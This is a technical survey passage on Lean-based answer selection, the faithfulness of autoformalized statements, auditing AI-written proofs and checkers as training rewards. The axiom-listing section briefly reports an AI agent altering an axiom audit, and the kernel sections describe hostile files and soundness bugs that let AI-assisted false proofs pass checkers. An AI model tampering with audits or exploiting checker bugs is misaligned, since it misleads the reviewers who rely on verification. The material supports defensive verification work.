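A failed attempt does not show that an answer is wrong, because provers often fail on true statements. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, gave an open 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek one attempt at each of eight candidate answers per problem, on 83 American high-school competition problems. It proved the correct answer to 14.5% of the problems. Suppose an answer has a 3/8 (0.375) chance of being correct before this prover tries and fails to prove it. If the prover proves correct answers 14.5% of the time and never proves wrong ones, the failure lowers that chance only to about 0.34. To refute an answer, the prover would have to prove that it is wrong. If a problem asks for a count, for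 example, a proof that the count is 12 also refutes the answer 8.

A successful proof also doesn't show that a candidate's own reasoning is sound, because in most of these systems the prover works only from the formal statement. The flawed solution that adds four "for the four quadrants" also ends in 12, so a proof that the answer is 12 would support its answer as much as a careful solution's. As with code execution, confirming the final statement doesn't help the system choose among written proofs.

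### Faithful statements

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original problem. Suppose the autoformalizer writes ℕ, the natural numbers, in place of ℤ. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so the solutions are (0, 5), (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). A prover can then give a valid proof that the count is 4, and 12 can't be proved. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original problem, and this one is unfaithful.

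The next table shows how several translations would affect the running example. It assumes that the prover finds every proof that exists and that the system takes a majority vote among the candidates whose answers it has proved.

| Formal statement for a candidate answer N | Provable values of N | Proved candidates | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly N integer solutions | 12 | the three with 12 | 12 |
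| There are exactly N solutions in natural numbers | 4 | none | 8, by the ordinary vote |
| There are exactly N solutions in nonzero integers | 8 | the four with 8 | 8 |
| Some set of N different integer solutions exists | 0 to 12 | all with 8 or 12 | 8 |
| If every integer solution has x > 0, there are exactly N | every N | all eight | 8 |

The statement in the last row is vacuous, meaning that its assumption is false and therefore implies anything. The assumption is false because (−3, 4) is a solution. The third row is the most dangerous for this pool because the translation contains the same mistake as the most common wrong answer, so that answer has a formal proof.

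Early autoformalizers often made such mistakes. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) examined 150 machine translations into Isabelle, another proof assistant, and found only 38 perfect.

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle to select answers. Google's Minerva models wrote 64 solutions to each problem. Because a formal statement has to be a claim, the system added "Show that it is" and the candidate's answer to each question. It then made ten attempts to verify each candidate. In each attempt, it translated the claim, wrote a formal outline of the solution, and left Isabelle's automatic tools to fill the gaps. A candidate counted as verified if any attempt succeeded. The system then took a majority vote among the verified candidates, or among all candidates if none were verified. On GSM8K, this beat ordinary majority voting by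 more than 12%.

Making ten translations gives both correct and wrong answers more chances to pass. If each translation independently had a 2% chance of making a given wrong answer provable, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of the ten did so. Zhou and colleagues therefore used two filters on the translations. To find vacuous statements, they replaced the conclusion with `False` and ran the automatic tools again. If the tools could prove `False`, the assumptions contradicted each other. This filter would catch the last row of the table but none of the others. They also asked the language model whether each translation was faithful, although they note that this filter can reject good statements and miss bad ones.

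More recent work has added numerical checks. On the counting problem, such a check could compute the formal count over the natural numbers, which is 4, and show that it differs from the count found by a direct search over the integers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that numerical and vacuity checks caught errors that every language-model judge had missed. But these checks apply only to theorems that a program can evaluate numerically or to complete proofs.

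### Small gains in the first Lean system

In *FANS* (March 2025), Yao, Wang and Zhang brought the method to Lean 4, the current version of the language. They trained a translator on 162,181 pairs of natural-language and formal statements and used existing provers. One version of their system votes among the proved candidates but falls back to an ordinary vote if the winner has too few votes, which limits the damage from a single mistranslation. Another version combines the proofs with an outcome reward model.

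The paper's largest reported gains, 1.91% on MATH-500 and 8.33% on a 2023 competition set, are relative. With candidate answers from DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.8% on MATH-500, a gain of six problems out of 500, and from 30.0% to 32.5% on the competition set, a gain of one problem out of 40. The baseline already used a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which left less room for the proofs to improve accuracy. With candidates from the weaker Mistral-7B and no reward model, FANS reached 36.4% on MATH-500, compared with 33.8% for majority voting.

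Yao and colleagues list a high rate of false positives and weak provers among the method's main limitations. Some translations turned an equation to solve into a statement that is always true. The method was also less useful for geometry and combinatorics problems because Lean's libraries covered those subjects less well than algebra and number theory.

### One translation for every candidate

FANS translates the whole problem again for each candidate. This takes a lot of computation, and the quality of the translation can vary between candidates. In June 2026, Feng and Shi proposed translating the problem once and changing only the answer. Their system, BASE, starts with a list of eight different answers that a solver has ranked by confidence. It translates the problem with the first answer. If the resulting statement isn't well formed, it tries the second answer, and so on until it gets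 a well-formed statement.

It then edits this statement for the remaining candidates. A simple text replacement changes 12 to 8 in the counting theorem. Other answers need more work because, for example, 3√13 becomes `3 * Real.sqrt 13` in Lean. For these, a trained model called LeanScribe finds the part of the statement that holds the answer and writes a short Python function to convert the other answers. One call to LeanScribe is enough for all the remaining candidates.

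BASE averaged between 1.23 and 1.70 autoformalizer calls per problem, while translating each candidate separately takes eight. It was also more accurate than separate translation in all twelve combinations of three solvers and four problem sets, by 0.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The largest gain, from 40.0% to 63.3% on AIME 2024, is seven problems out of 30.

But BASE returns the highest-ranked candidate whose statement is well formed, without using proofs to choose the answer. On the counting problem, the statements for 8, 12 and 16 are all well formed, so BASE would return whichever answer the solver ranked first. Feng and Shi acknowledge that BASE doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

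Much of BASE's accuracy gain seems to come from losing fewer correct answers in translation. When the correct answer was on the list, separate translation produced a well-formed statement for it 67% to 88% of the time, while BASE did so at least 96% of the time. A selector that accepts nearly every statement mostly follows the solver's ranking. The main results compare BASE with separate translation, so they don't show how much either method improves on returning the solver's first answer.

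Feng and Shi also put BASE into a pipeline modeled on FANS, with proofs, a language-model judge and a majority vote. Autoformalizer calls fell by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8, but accuracy hardly changed. It went from 88.2% to 88.6% on MATH-500 and from 62.7% to 61.4% on the 83 competition problems, and stayed at 13.3% on AIME 2024.

A formal proof alone is poor evidence for an answer when the translator is as unreliable as this one. Selecting by proof alone, with one attempt per candidate, gave an accuracy of only 4% to 31%. Wrong answers received complete proofs about 7% of the time, and each list contained at least seven wrong answers. On the 83 competition problems, the prover completed proofs for 8.1% of the 664 candidate statements, or about 54. The correct answer had a proof on 12 problems, so about 42 of the proofs were for wrong answers, presumably because the statements were unfaithful.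 By the same calculation, a little under half of the proofs on MATH-500 were for wrong answers.

### One proof attempt for all candidates

BASE reduces the work of translation, but the prover still has to handle each answer separately. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that gives the prover all the answers together. The system translates the problem once, with an empty slot in place of the answer. The prover takes this template and the list of candidates, then writes one proof and a short list of the values for which the proof should work. The system puts each listed value into the slot, and Lean checks the same proof with each value.

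Suppose a prover finds a proof in 20% of its attempts at a true statement and has eight attempts. If it divides them among the answers 8, 12 and 16, it may try the correct answer, 12, only three times, which gives it a 0.49 probability of success. If it can choose among all three answers in every attempt and always picks 12, the probability is 0.83. A real prover will sometimes pick the wrong answer, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

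The prover can also propose an answer that isn't on the list, but only when all the candidates are integers or finite decimals. Without this restriction, a prover solving for all real x with x² = 4 could give "the set of all x with x² = 4" as its answer. Lean would accept a proof that the set equals itself, and the problem would remain unsolved. The restriction doesn't protect against unfaithful statements. If the counting problem is translated with natural numbers, a prover limited to 8, 12 and 16 finds no proof and the system takes a vote. A prover that can propose its own answer can find and prove 4, which the system then returns.

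The researchers trained provers of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to work this way and compared them with the models they had started from, which proved each candidate separately. The test had 630 problems: MATH-500, 40 problems from a 2023 competition, and the 90 AIME problems of 2024 to 2026. Each of four small solvers wrote eight responses per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the problems, and each prover had at most eight attempts per problem. If Lean accepted nothing, the system took a majority vote over the eight responses. These are the final accuracies in percent:

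| Solver | Majority vote | Separate proofs, 1.7B | Separate proofs, 4B | Joint proof, 1.7B | Joint proof, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.8 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.1 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

Proofs helped every solver, but the strongest gained only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, or one to four problems. The provers mostly succeeded on problems that this solver already answered consistently. Given this solver's candidate answers, the 4-billion-parameter joint prover proved the correct answer to 46.5% of all the problems, but to only three of the 90 from AIME. The prover seldom finds a proof for hard problems, where majority vote has the most room for improvement.

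For the weakest solver, at least one of the eight responses was correct on 66.7% of the problems. The smaller joint prover's gain of 6.9 points is half the gap between the vote's accuracy and that 66.7%. Some of the gain may not come from selection, because the prover could propose its own answers. In a separate test with open autoformalizers, the smaller prover found a value that Lean accepted for 26.1% of the statements when it received no candidates. This rose to 35.7% when the list of candidates included the correct answer and fell to 22.3% when the list had only wrong answers, which suggests that wrong candidates mislead the prover.

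The gain is also less useful than it looks because the translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, is far more capable than the 0.8-billion-parameter solver and could probably have answered most of these problems itself. The experiment shows that proofs can correct a weak solver's vote when the translations are good, but a developer with access to such a translator would have little reason to use the weak solver.

The joint method's clearest benefit is that it needs less computation. Across both pairs of provers, it matched the proof accuracy of separate proofs while using about one sixth as many tokens of prover output per problem (16,400 instead of 104,700). Checking the proofs in Lean took 45% as much time. The token counts exclude the solver and the translator.

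Of the values that Lean accepted, 0.7% to 1.2% were wrong, a far lower error rate than in Feng and Shi's proof experiment. The stronger translator is probably the main reason, but repeated samples from a solver also tend to include fewer different wrong answers than a list that must contain eight distinct answers.

### Two proved answers reveal a bad translation

If a problem has exactly one answer, a faithful statement can be provable for only one value, so if Lean accepts proofs for two values, the translation is unfaithful. In the earlier table, this test would catch the statement with the false assumption and the statement that some set of N solutions exists, which is provable for both 8 and 12. The system can run the test without the correct answer or a language-model judge. To make the test more effective, Lin and colleagues gave their provers a larger training reward when one proof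 worked for two different values.

The test covered translations from three open autoformalizers with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each statement came with the correct answer and seven wrong ones, and both provers made ten attempts. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements, and the test flagged 5.4% of all statements as unfaithful. Among statements with an accepted answer, it flagged about 9% on MATH-500 and between 36% and 60% on the three harder AIME sets. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, it flagged 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8%.

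Some errors in the flagged statements are hard to see. One AIME problem describes a strictly increasing sequence of positive integers with a condition for every positive integer k. The translation also applied the condition to k = 0. Natural-number subtraction in Lean never goes below 0, so the index 2k − 1 became 0 instead of −1, and the condition forced two consecutive terms to be equal. This contradicted the strict increase, so Lean accepted both 1 and 504 as the first term. In a simpler case, the problem asked for the quotient of two polynomials, but the translation didn't limit the degree of the remainder, so any quotient was provable.

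Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 225 flagged statements without knowing that Lean had accepted proofs of two different values for each. They agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. After learning about the two values, both models changed their verdicts on all 17. This reversal isn't independent confirmation, because the follow-up question practically revealed the expected verdict. The two accepted proofs are stronger evidence that a statement is unfaithful, provided the original problem has only one answer.

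An unfaithful statement passes the test if it is provable for only one value. With natural numbers, only 4 is provable. With nonzero integers, only 8 is provable, so the test finds nothing wrong and the system returns 8 with a valid proof. The prover can also miss a second provable value, which is more likely on hard problems. In the answer-selection experiment, the system stopped at the first accepted proof, so a second value could appear only if the same proof also worked for it. The test also doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers.

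### Checking single steps

A system can also use Lean to check the steps of a candidate solution, which are usually easier to prove than the final answer. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each step into a theorem whose assumptions come from the earlier text and whose conclusion is the new claim. Each step receives one of four labels: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. A very small neural network computes a score for the solution from the sequence of labels, and the system combines this score with a PRM's score.

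When a candidate answers 8 on the counting problem, Lean can easily confirm that 9 + 16 = 25 and that all eight listed pairs are solutions. The claim that the list is complete should get the label for a missing proof. But a true step that is too hard for the prover gets the same label, so the system doesn't reject a solution for a single failure.

With five candidates per problem, these were the results on MATH-500, in percent:

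| Generator | Majority vote | Best PRM alone | Lean labels alone | Lean labels and PRM | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

The labels alone did worse than the best PRM, but the network that takes them as input receives none of the solution's text. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy, but in these tests it gained at most two points over the PRM and required about four to eight times as many model queries. Liu and colleagues found that for the weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it could still be better to use the extra computation to generate more candidates and score them with a less computationally intensive reward model.

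## Auditing results with Lean

A selector that returns 12 because Lean accepted a proof relies on four conditions. The formal statement and every definition in it must match the original claim. The proof must not depend on an unproved assumption. The kernel must have checked the submitted proof against the intended statement. The kernel must also be correct. Each condition can fail independently and needs a different check. The table shows how the selector could return the wrong answer, 8.

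| Condition | How 8 could get through | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions match the claim | A definition of "solution" leaves out the pairs with a zero | A person reads them |
| The proof adds no assumption | An axiom states that the list of eight pairs is complete | A listing of the axioms |
| The kernel checked this proof of this statement | Code in the submitted file interferes with the checking | The comparator tool, and a replay in a clean process |
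| The kernel is correct | A bug lets an invalid step pass | Independent kernels |

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a similar list of questions to ask about any Lean code written by AI. Torres (2026) summarizes the list in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The four questions are whether the theorem expresses the original claim, whether the code proves it in exactly that form, whether Lean can compile the code, and whether the proof exploits an error in the kernel.

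### Reading the statement and its definitions

A short theorem can hide its fault in a definition. Suppose someone submits this:

```
def IsSolution (p : ℤ × ℤ) : Prop :=
  p.1 ^ 2 + p.2 ^ 2 = 25 ∧ p.1 * p.2 ≠ 0

theorem count : {p | IsSolution p}.ncard = 8 := by
  ...
```

The last part of the definition excludes every pair containing a zero, so the theorem is true and has a valid proof. A reader who looks only at the theorem sees a count of the solutions but not the exclusion. The test for two provable answers can't detect the exclusion, as with the earlier translation into nonzero integers.

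A person who knows the original problem therefore has to read the definitions as well as the theorem. They can test a definition by trying to prove something that should follow from it. Here, (0, 5) should be a solution, but `IsSolution (0, 5)` is false. Definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, are safer than new ones because many people have read them and proved theorems with them.

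An auditor has to read only the statement and its definitions, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. This is the method's main attraction for very long proofs.

Benchmarks also need checking. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (June 2026) reports misstated problems in formal benchmarks and errors in how researchers evaluate systems on them. A misstated problem can lower scores if it is false, since no prover can prove it, or raise them if its assumptions contradict each other, since any prover that finds the contradiction can prove it easily.

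### Listing the assumptions

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones: logically equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from anything nonempty, and equivalent elements become equal when grouped into classes. The command `#print axioms count` lists every axiom the theorem `count` depends on, including those used by its lemmas. A `sorry` anywhere in the proof also appears in the list.

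A submission for the answer 8 over all the integers might add an axiom that the eight pairs made from 3 and 4 are the only solutions. The listing would show this axiom, which is false because 0² + 5² = 25. From the resulting contradiction, Lean could prove that the count is 8, 16 or any other number.

An extra axiom can be legitimate. Someone formalizing a long argument might assume a published theorem that Mathlib doesn't contain yet. The result is then conditional on that theorem, which readers can see in the listing and check.

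The listing is only as reliable as the person or system that runs it. In September 2026, an AI agent altered an axiom audit during a formalization of MIP\*=RE, a theorem about which problems a verifier can check by questioning provers that share quantum entanglement. A later audit revealed the change. Whoever receives a proof should rerun the audit with tools that the proof's author cannot edit.

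### Comparator and replay in a clean process

A Lean file can run code while Lean is reading it. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the nonprofit that develops it. His January 2026 talk, *The State of Lean*, describes the language as very extensible, with its own tools written in Lean (de Moura, 2026). This extensibility lets mathematicians write new notation and automation, but it also lets a hostile file interfere with the program meant to check it.

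Lean's users knew about this weakness. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that someone had proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, and that community members immediately found many ways to cheat it. She trusted Mathlib, whose contributions people review, but regretted that Lean itself offered no such guarantee against a dishonest author.

Comparator, which the developers were already testing at the time of that discussion, addresses this. Lean FRO's *About* page dates Comparator's launch to June 2026 and describes it as a sandboxed judge that exports proofs and independently rechecks them. The reviewer first writes a trusted file containing the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submission in a restricted environment and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data, which can't run code. It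 then checks that the exported theorem has the same statement as the trusted one, including the underlying definitions, that its proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof when replaying it in a fresh process.

For the counting problem, the trusted file would contain the theorem about all integer pairs. Comparator would reject the submission that defines its own `IsSolution`, because its theorem has a different statement. But if the reviewer mistakenly used natural numbers in the trusted file, comparator would require submissions to prove that incorrect statement.

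A tool like this protects only the results that someone runs it on. According to Torres, Buzzard noted on November 12 that nobody had yet run these tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because any statement follows from a falsehood. Lean's developers fixed at least five between July and September 2026. The table lists them in general terms. Besides the official kernel and comparator, it refers to nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust; lean4lean, another reimplementation of the kernel; and lean-inductive-models, a newer checker.

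| Release | Source of the bug | What it got past | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | Hostile code in the same process as the kernel | Official kernel | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, July 28 | Missing check in some data-type declarations | Official kernel, comparator, lean4lean | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | Equality test affected by earlier queries | Official kernel | nanoda, lean-inductive-models |
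| 4.34.0, September 14 | Skipped safety condition | Official kernel, nanoda | lean4lean, probably |
| 4.34.0, September 14 | Memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs | Official kernel | Kernels that don't use that software |

The first was the least serious. According to the *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* entry in the Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code alongside the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

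The second led to a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25. It was made with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. The conjecture says that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpted on a web forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, recounts that the developers pushed a fix an hour later. They classed the bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic that Lean implements.

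The same file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. The current nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the old copy had an unrelated one, which its maintainers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4lean could not serve as an independent checker here because its developers had copied this part of the official kernel's design, including the missing check. Comparator also gave no protection, as the Lean Language Reference notes in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, because its clean process still ran the faulty kernel.

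Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three, which he had found with the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, all three needed deliberately constructed input, so they mattered for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people compiling their own ordinary code. The release also added checks that the kernel hadn't needed before. It required a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large integers, because bugs in older versions could, in rare cases, lead Lean to unsound results. Lean users therefore have to trust somewhat more code than the kernel.

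### How much independent kernels add

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for trust, which is that developers have written kernels in several languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. At least two of the five bugs in the 2026 record were also in a second checker, so the record supports a weaker claim. For each bug, at least one available check stopped it or, in the case of the skipped safety condition, probably would have.

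A second kernel helps less the more flaws it shares with the first. Suppose each would accept one in 1,000 of the false proofs submitted. If their errors were independent, both would accept one in a million. If a tenth of the first kernel's false acceptances came from shared flaws, both would accept about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Kernels in different languages are more independent if they were also designed separately, which was not true of this part of lean4lean.

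Even these figures are optimistic if someone is searching for a false proof that passes both. The Collatz file combined two unrelated bugs in two programs. An author can search for such combinations by testing against old versions of every public checker, so a reviewer needs current versions of all of them. Old results may also need rechecking after a kernel is repaired, since acceptance by the faulty kernel is weaker evidence than it seemed.

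The repair was reassuringly fast, taking one hour from Gopinathan's report, although Kumar's file had already been public for three days. The AI models that find bugs also help the developers fix them. An ordinary proof written in good faith is very unlikely to exploit one of these bugs by accident. But a proof written by a model that has tried many ways to get the kernel to accept it deserves the full set of checks, even if nobody intended to cheat.

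### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or can "blow up", with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that its agents had proved that blow-up can happen. The agents worked for 88 hours, and another AI model then spent 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

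In this proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* compares the force to flicking a spinning top. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the central question is whether a blow-up under such a force satisfies the Clay Institute's formulation.

In the institute's official description, the mathematician Charles Fefferman gives four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Two of them are about blow-up, and both allow a smooth outside force that meets certain conditions, so a forced blow-up can qualify. But many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can blow up without any force, which the forced result leaves open. Lean's kernel would accept a correct proof of either theorem, so people have to decide which one answers the question they were asking.

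On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution for the equations without a force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious and, in Torres's summary, considered the written proof readable but incomplete.

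In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that OpenAI's Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it does not show that the written proof in OpenAI's paper is correct, because the two arguments differ.

They first show how this can happen with the simple claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which at x = 0 give −1 instead of the correct value, 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the right factors. The kernel's acceptance of that proof confirmed the theorem but not the argument the user had supplied.

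In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation, together with its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. A bound that needs more derivatives is weaker, so the Lean code doesn't prove the lemma as written. The difference comes from two infinite sums, whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the written proof and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. The faster decay requires one more derivative.

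Despite this mismatch, the paper's shorter argument for the lemma looks sound, because the sum runs over a two-dimensional grid, where inverse cubes already add up to a finite total. In a second case, a bound on the pressure, the Lean version depends on a quantity that the written one doesn't use, and the two are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that anyone who wants to rely on its lemmas has to check them separately.

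Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. People can still compare one particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues do.

The written proof matters because people hope to learn from it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but found it very hard to gain any understanding from it. The Lean code can give them more confidence in the conclusion, but it won't make the paper easier to read.

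### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known "trivial" set, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function.

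Nobody could read all of this, but an auditor doesn't have to. The theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition `RiemannHypothesis`. It states that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.) Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before the proof existed, so its wording can't have been adjusted to make the proof easier. They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is evidence that the definitions behave as they should.

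The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement endorsed by the Lean FRO. The audit covered each of the four conditions:

- For the statement, comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that the theorem is the one in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).
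- For the assumptions, Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- For the identity of the proof, dozens of people compiled the library separately and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. The checkers then worked on an exported copy that couldn't run code.
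- For the kernel, the communities used the official one and several others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement and names two, con-leche and con-ron, that come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

In Sutherland's runs, checking the proof took about 28 minutes with nanoda and about three with con-leche. Lean4lean hit a step limit in five of the files, then accepted them after he raised the limit. His own check of the full export with the official kernel was still running on November 22, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), although the communities had already reported that the official kernel accepted the proof.

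Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That leaves out a possible error in the definitions, which every checker would accept. Such an error is unlikely because the definitions are so widely used. A false proof of this size is also unlikely to get through so many kernels, particularly since the developers had fixed the five known bugs by mid-September.

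The formal proofs behind con-leche and con-ron strengthen the case, but they also rely on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that a Lean checker never accepts a falsehood must assume something beyond Lean's logic. Such a proof also can't rule out a fault in the compiler or the computer that runs the checker.

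The certificate applies only to Alpöge's code. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's conclusion may now be known to be true, but that doesn't fix any faulty steps in his argument.

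The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose report Torres summarizes, expected that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it if the code passed its checks.

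## Selectors as training signals

Developers also use checkers to train models, in two ways. In filtering, the system samples many solutions, keeps those a checker accepts, and trains the model to write similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new solutions throughout training. The checker's result for each solution serves as a reward, and training makes solutions with higher rewards more likely.

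An error matters more in training than in selection, because a wrong solution that passes the checker during training makes the model more likely to write similar ones for every user. A selector that returns a wrong solution gives one user a wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged.

### Repeated filtering

In the earlier example, the model is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. From 1,000 solutions, the checker keeps 270 correct and 70 wrong, so 20.6% of the training set is wrong. If the model learned to reproduce this set exactly, its accuracy would still rise from 30% to 79.4%. A second round with the same checker error rates would reduce the share of wrong solutions in the training set to 2.8%.

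This improvement depends on the checker making errors at random. Suppose instead that 70 of the 700 wrong solutions contain a mistake the checker never catches, and that it rejects the other 630. The first round has the same result, but in every later round the checker keeps all the solutions with that mistake and only 90% of the correct ones.

| Rounds of filtering | Wrong share, random errors | Wrong share, one blind spot |
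|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 28.3% |
| 14 | practically 0 | 50.5% |

Each round multiplies the probability of every kind of solution by the checker's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. After enough rounds, the kind with the highest acceptance rate dominates, even if it was rare at first. A low average false acceptance rate therefore doesn't make a checker safe for training. On the counting problem, the program that searches only from −4 to 4 accepts 8 and rejects the correct answer, 12, so one round of filtering with it could remove the correct answer completely.

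Filtering also favors easy problems. If the model solves one problem 55% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the checker has the original random error rates on both, the easy problem accounts for 79% of the accepted solutions. A developer could keep equal numbers of accepted solutions to each problem to give the model more practice on hard ones, but this would raise the share of wrong solutions in the training set from 20.6% to 38.1%.

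### How a verdict becomes a reward

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The system samples a group of solutions to one problem, gives each a reward r, and computes its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage, lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative advantage, and limits the size of each update.

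Of the eight solutions to the counting problem, three give the correct answer, 12. Rewarding correct answers gives each of these three an advantage of 1.29 and each of the other five −0.77. Rewarding the most common answer instead gives the four solutions ending in 8 an advantage of +1 and the other four, including the three correct ones, −1, so training makes the correct solutions less likely.

When all the solutions in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. With groups of eight, this happens about 66% of the time on a problem the model solves in 5% of attempts. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove problems that the starting model always or never solves, and later drop any group with equal rewards. Their training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on AIME 2024, AIME 2025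 and a programming benchmark from 57.8% to 72.8%.

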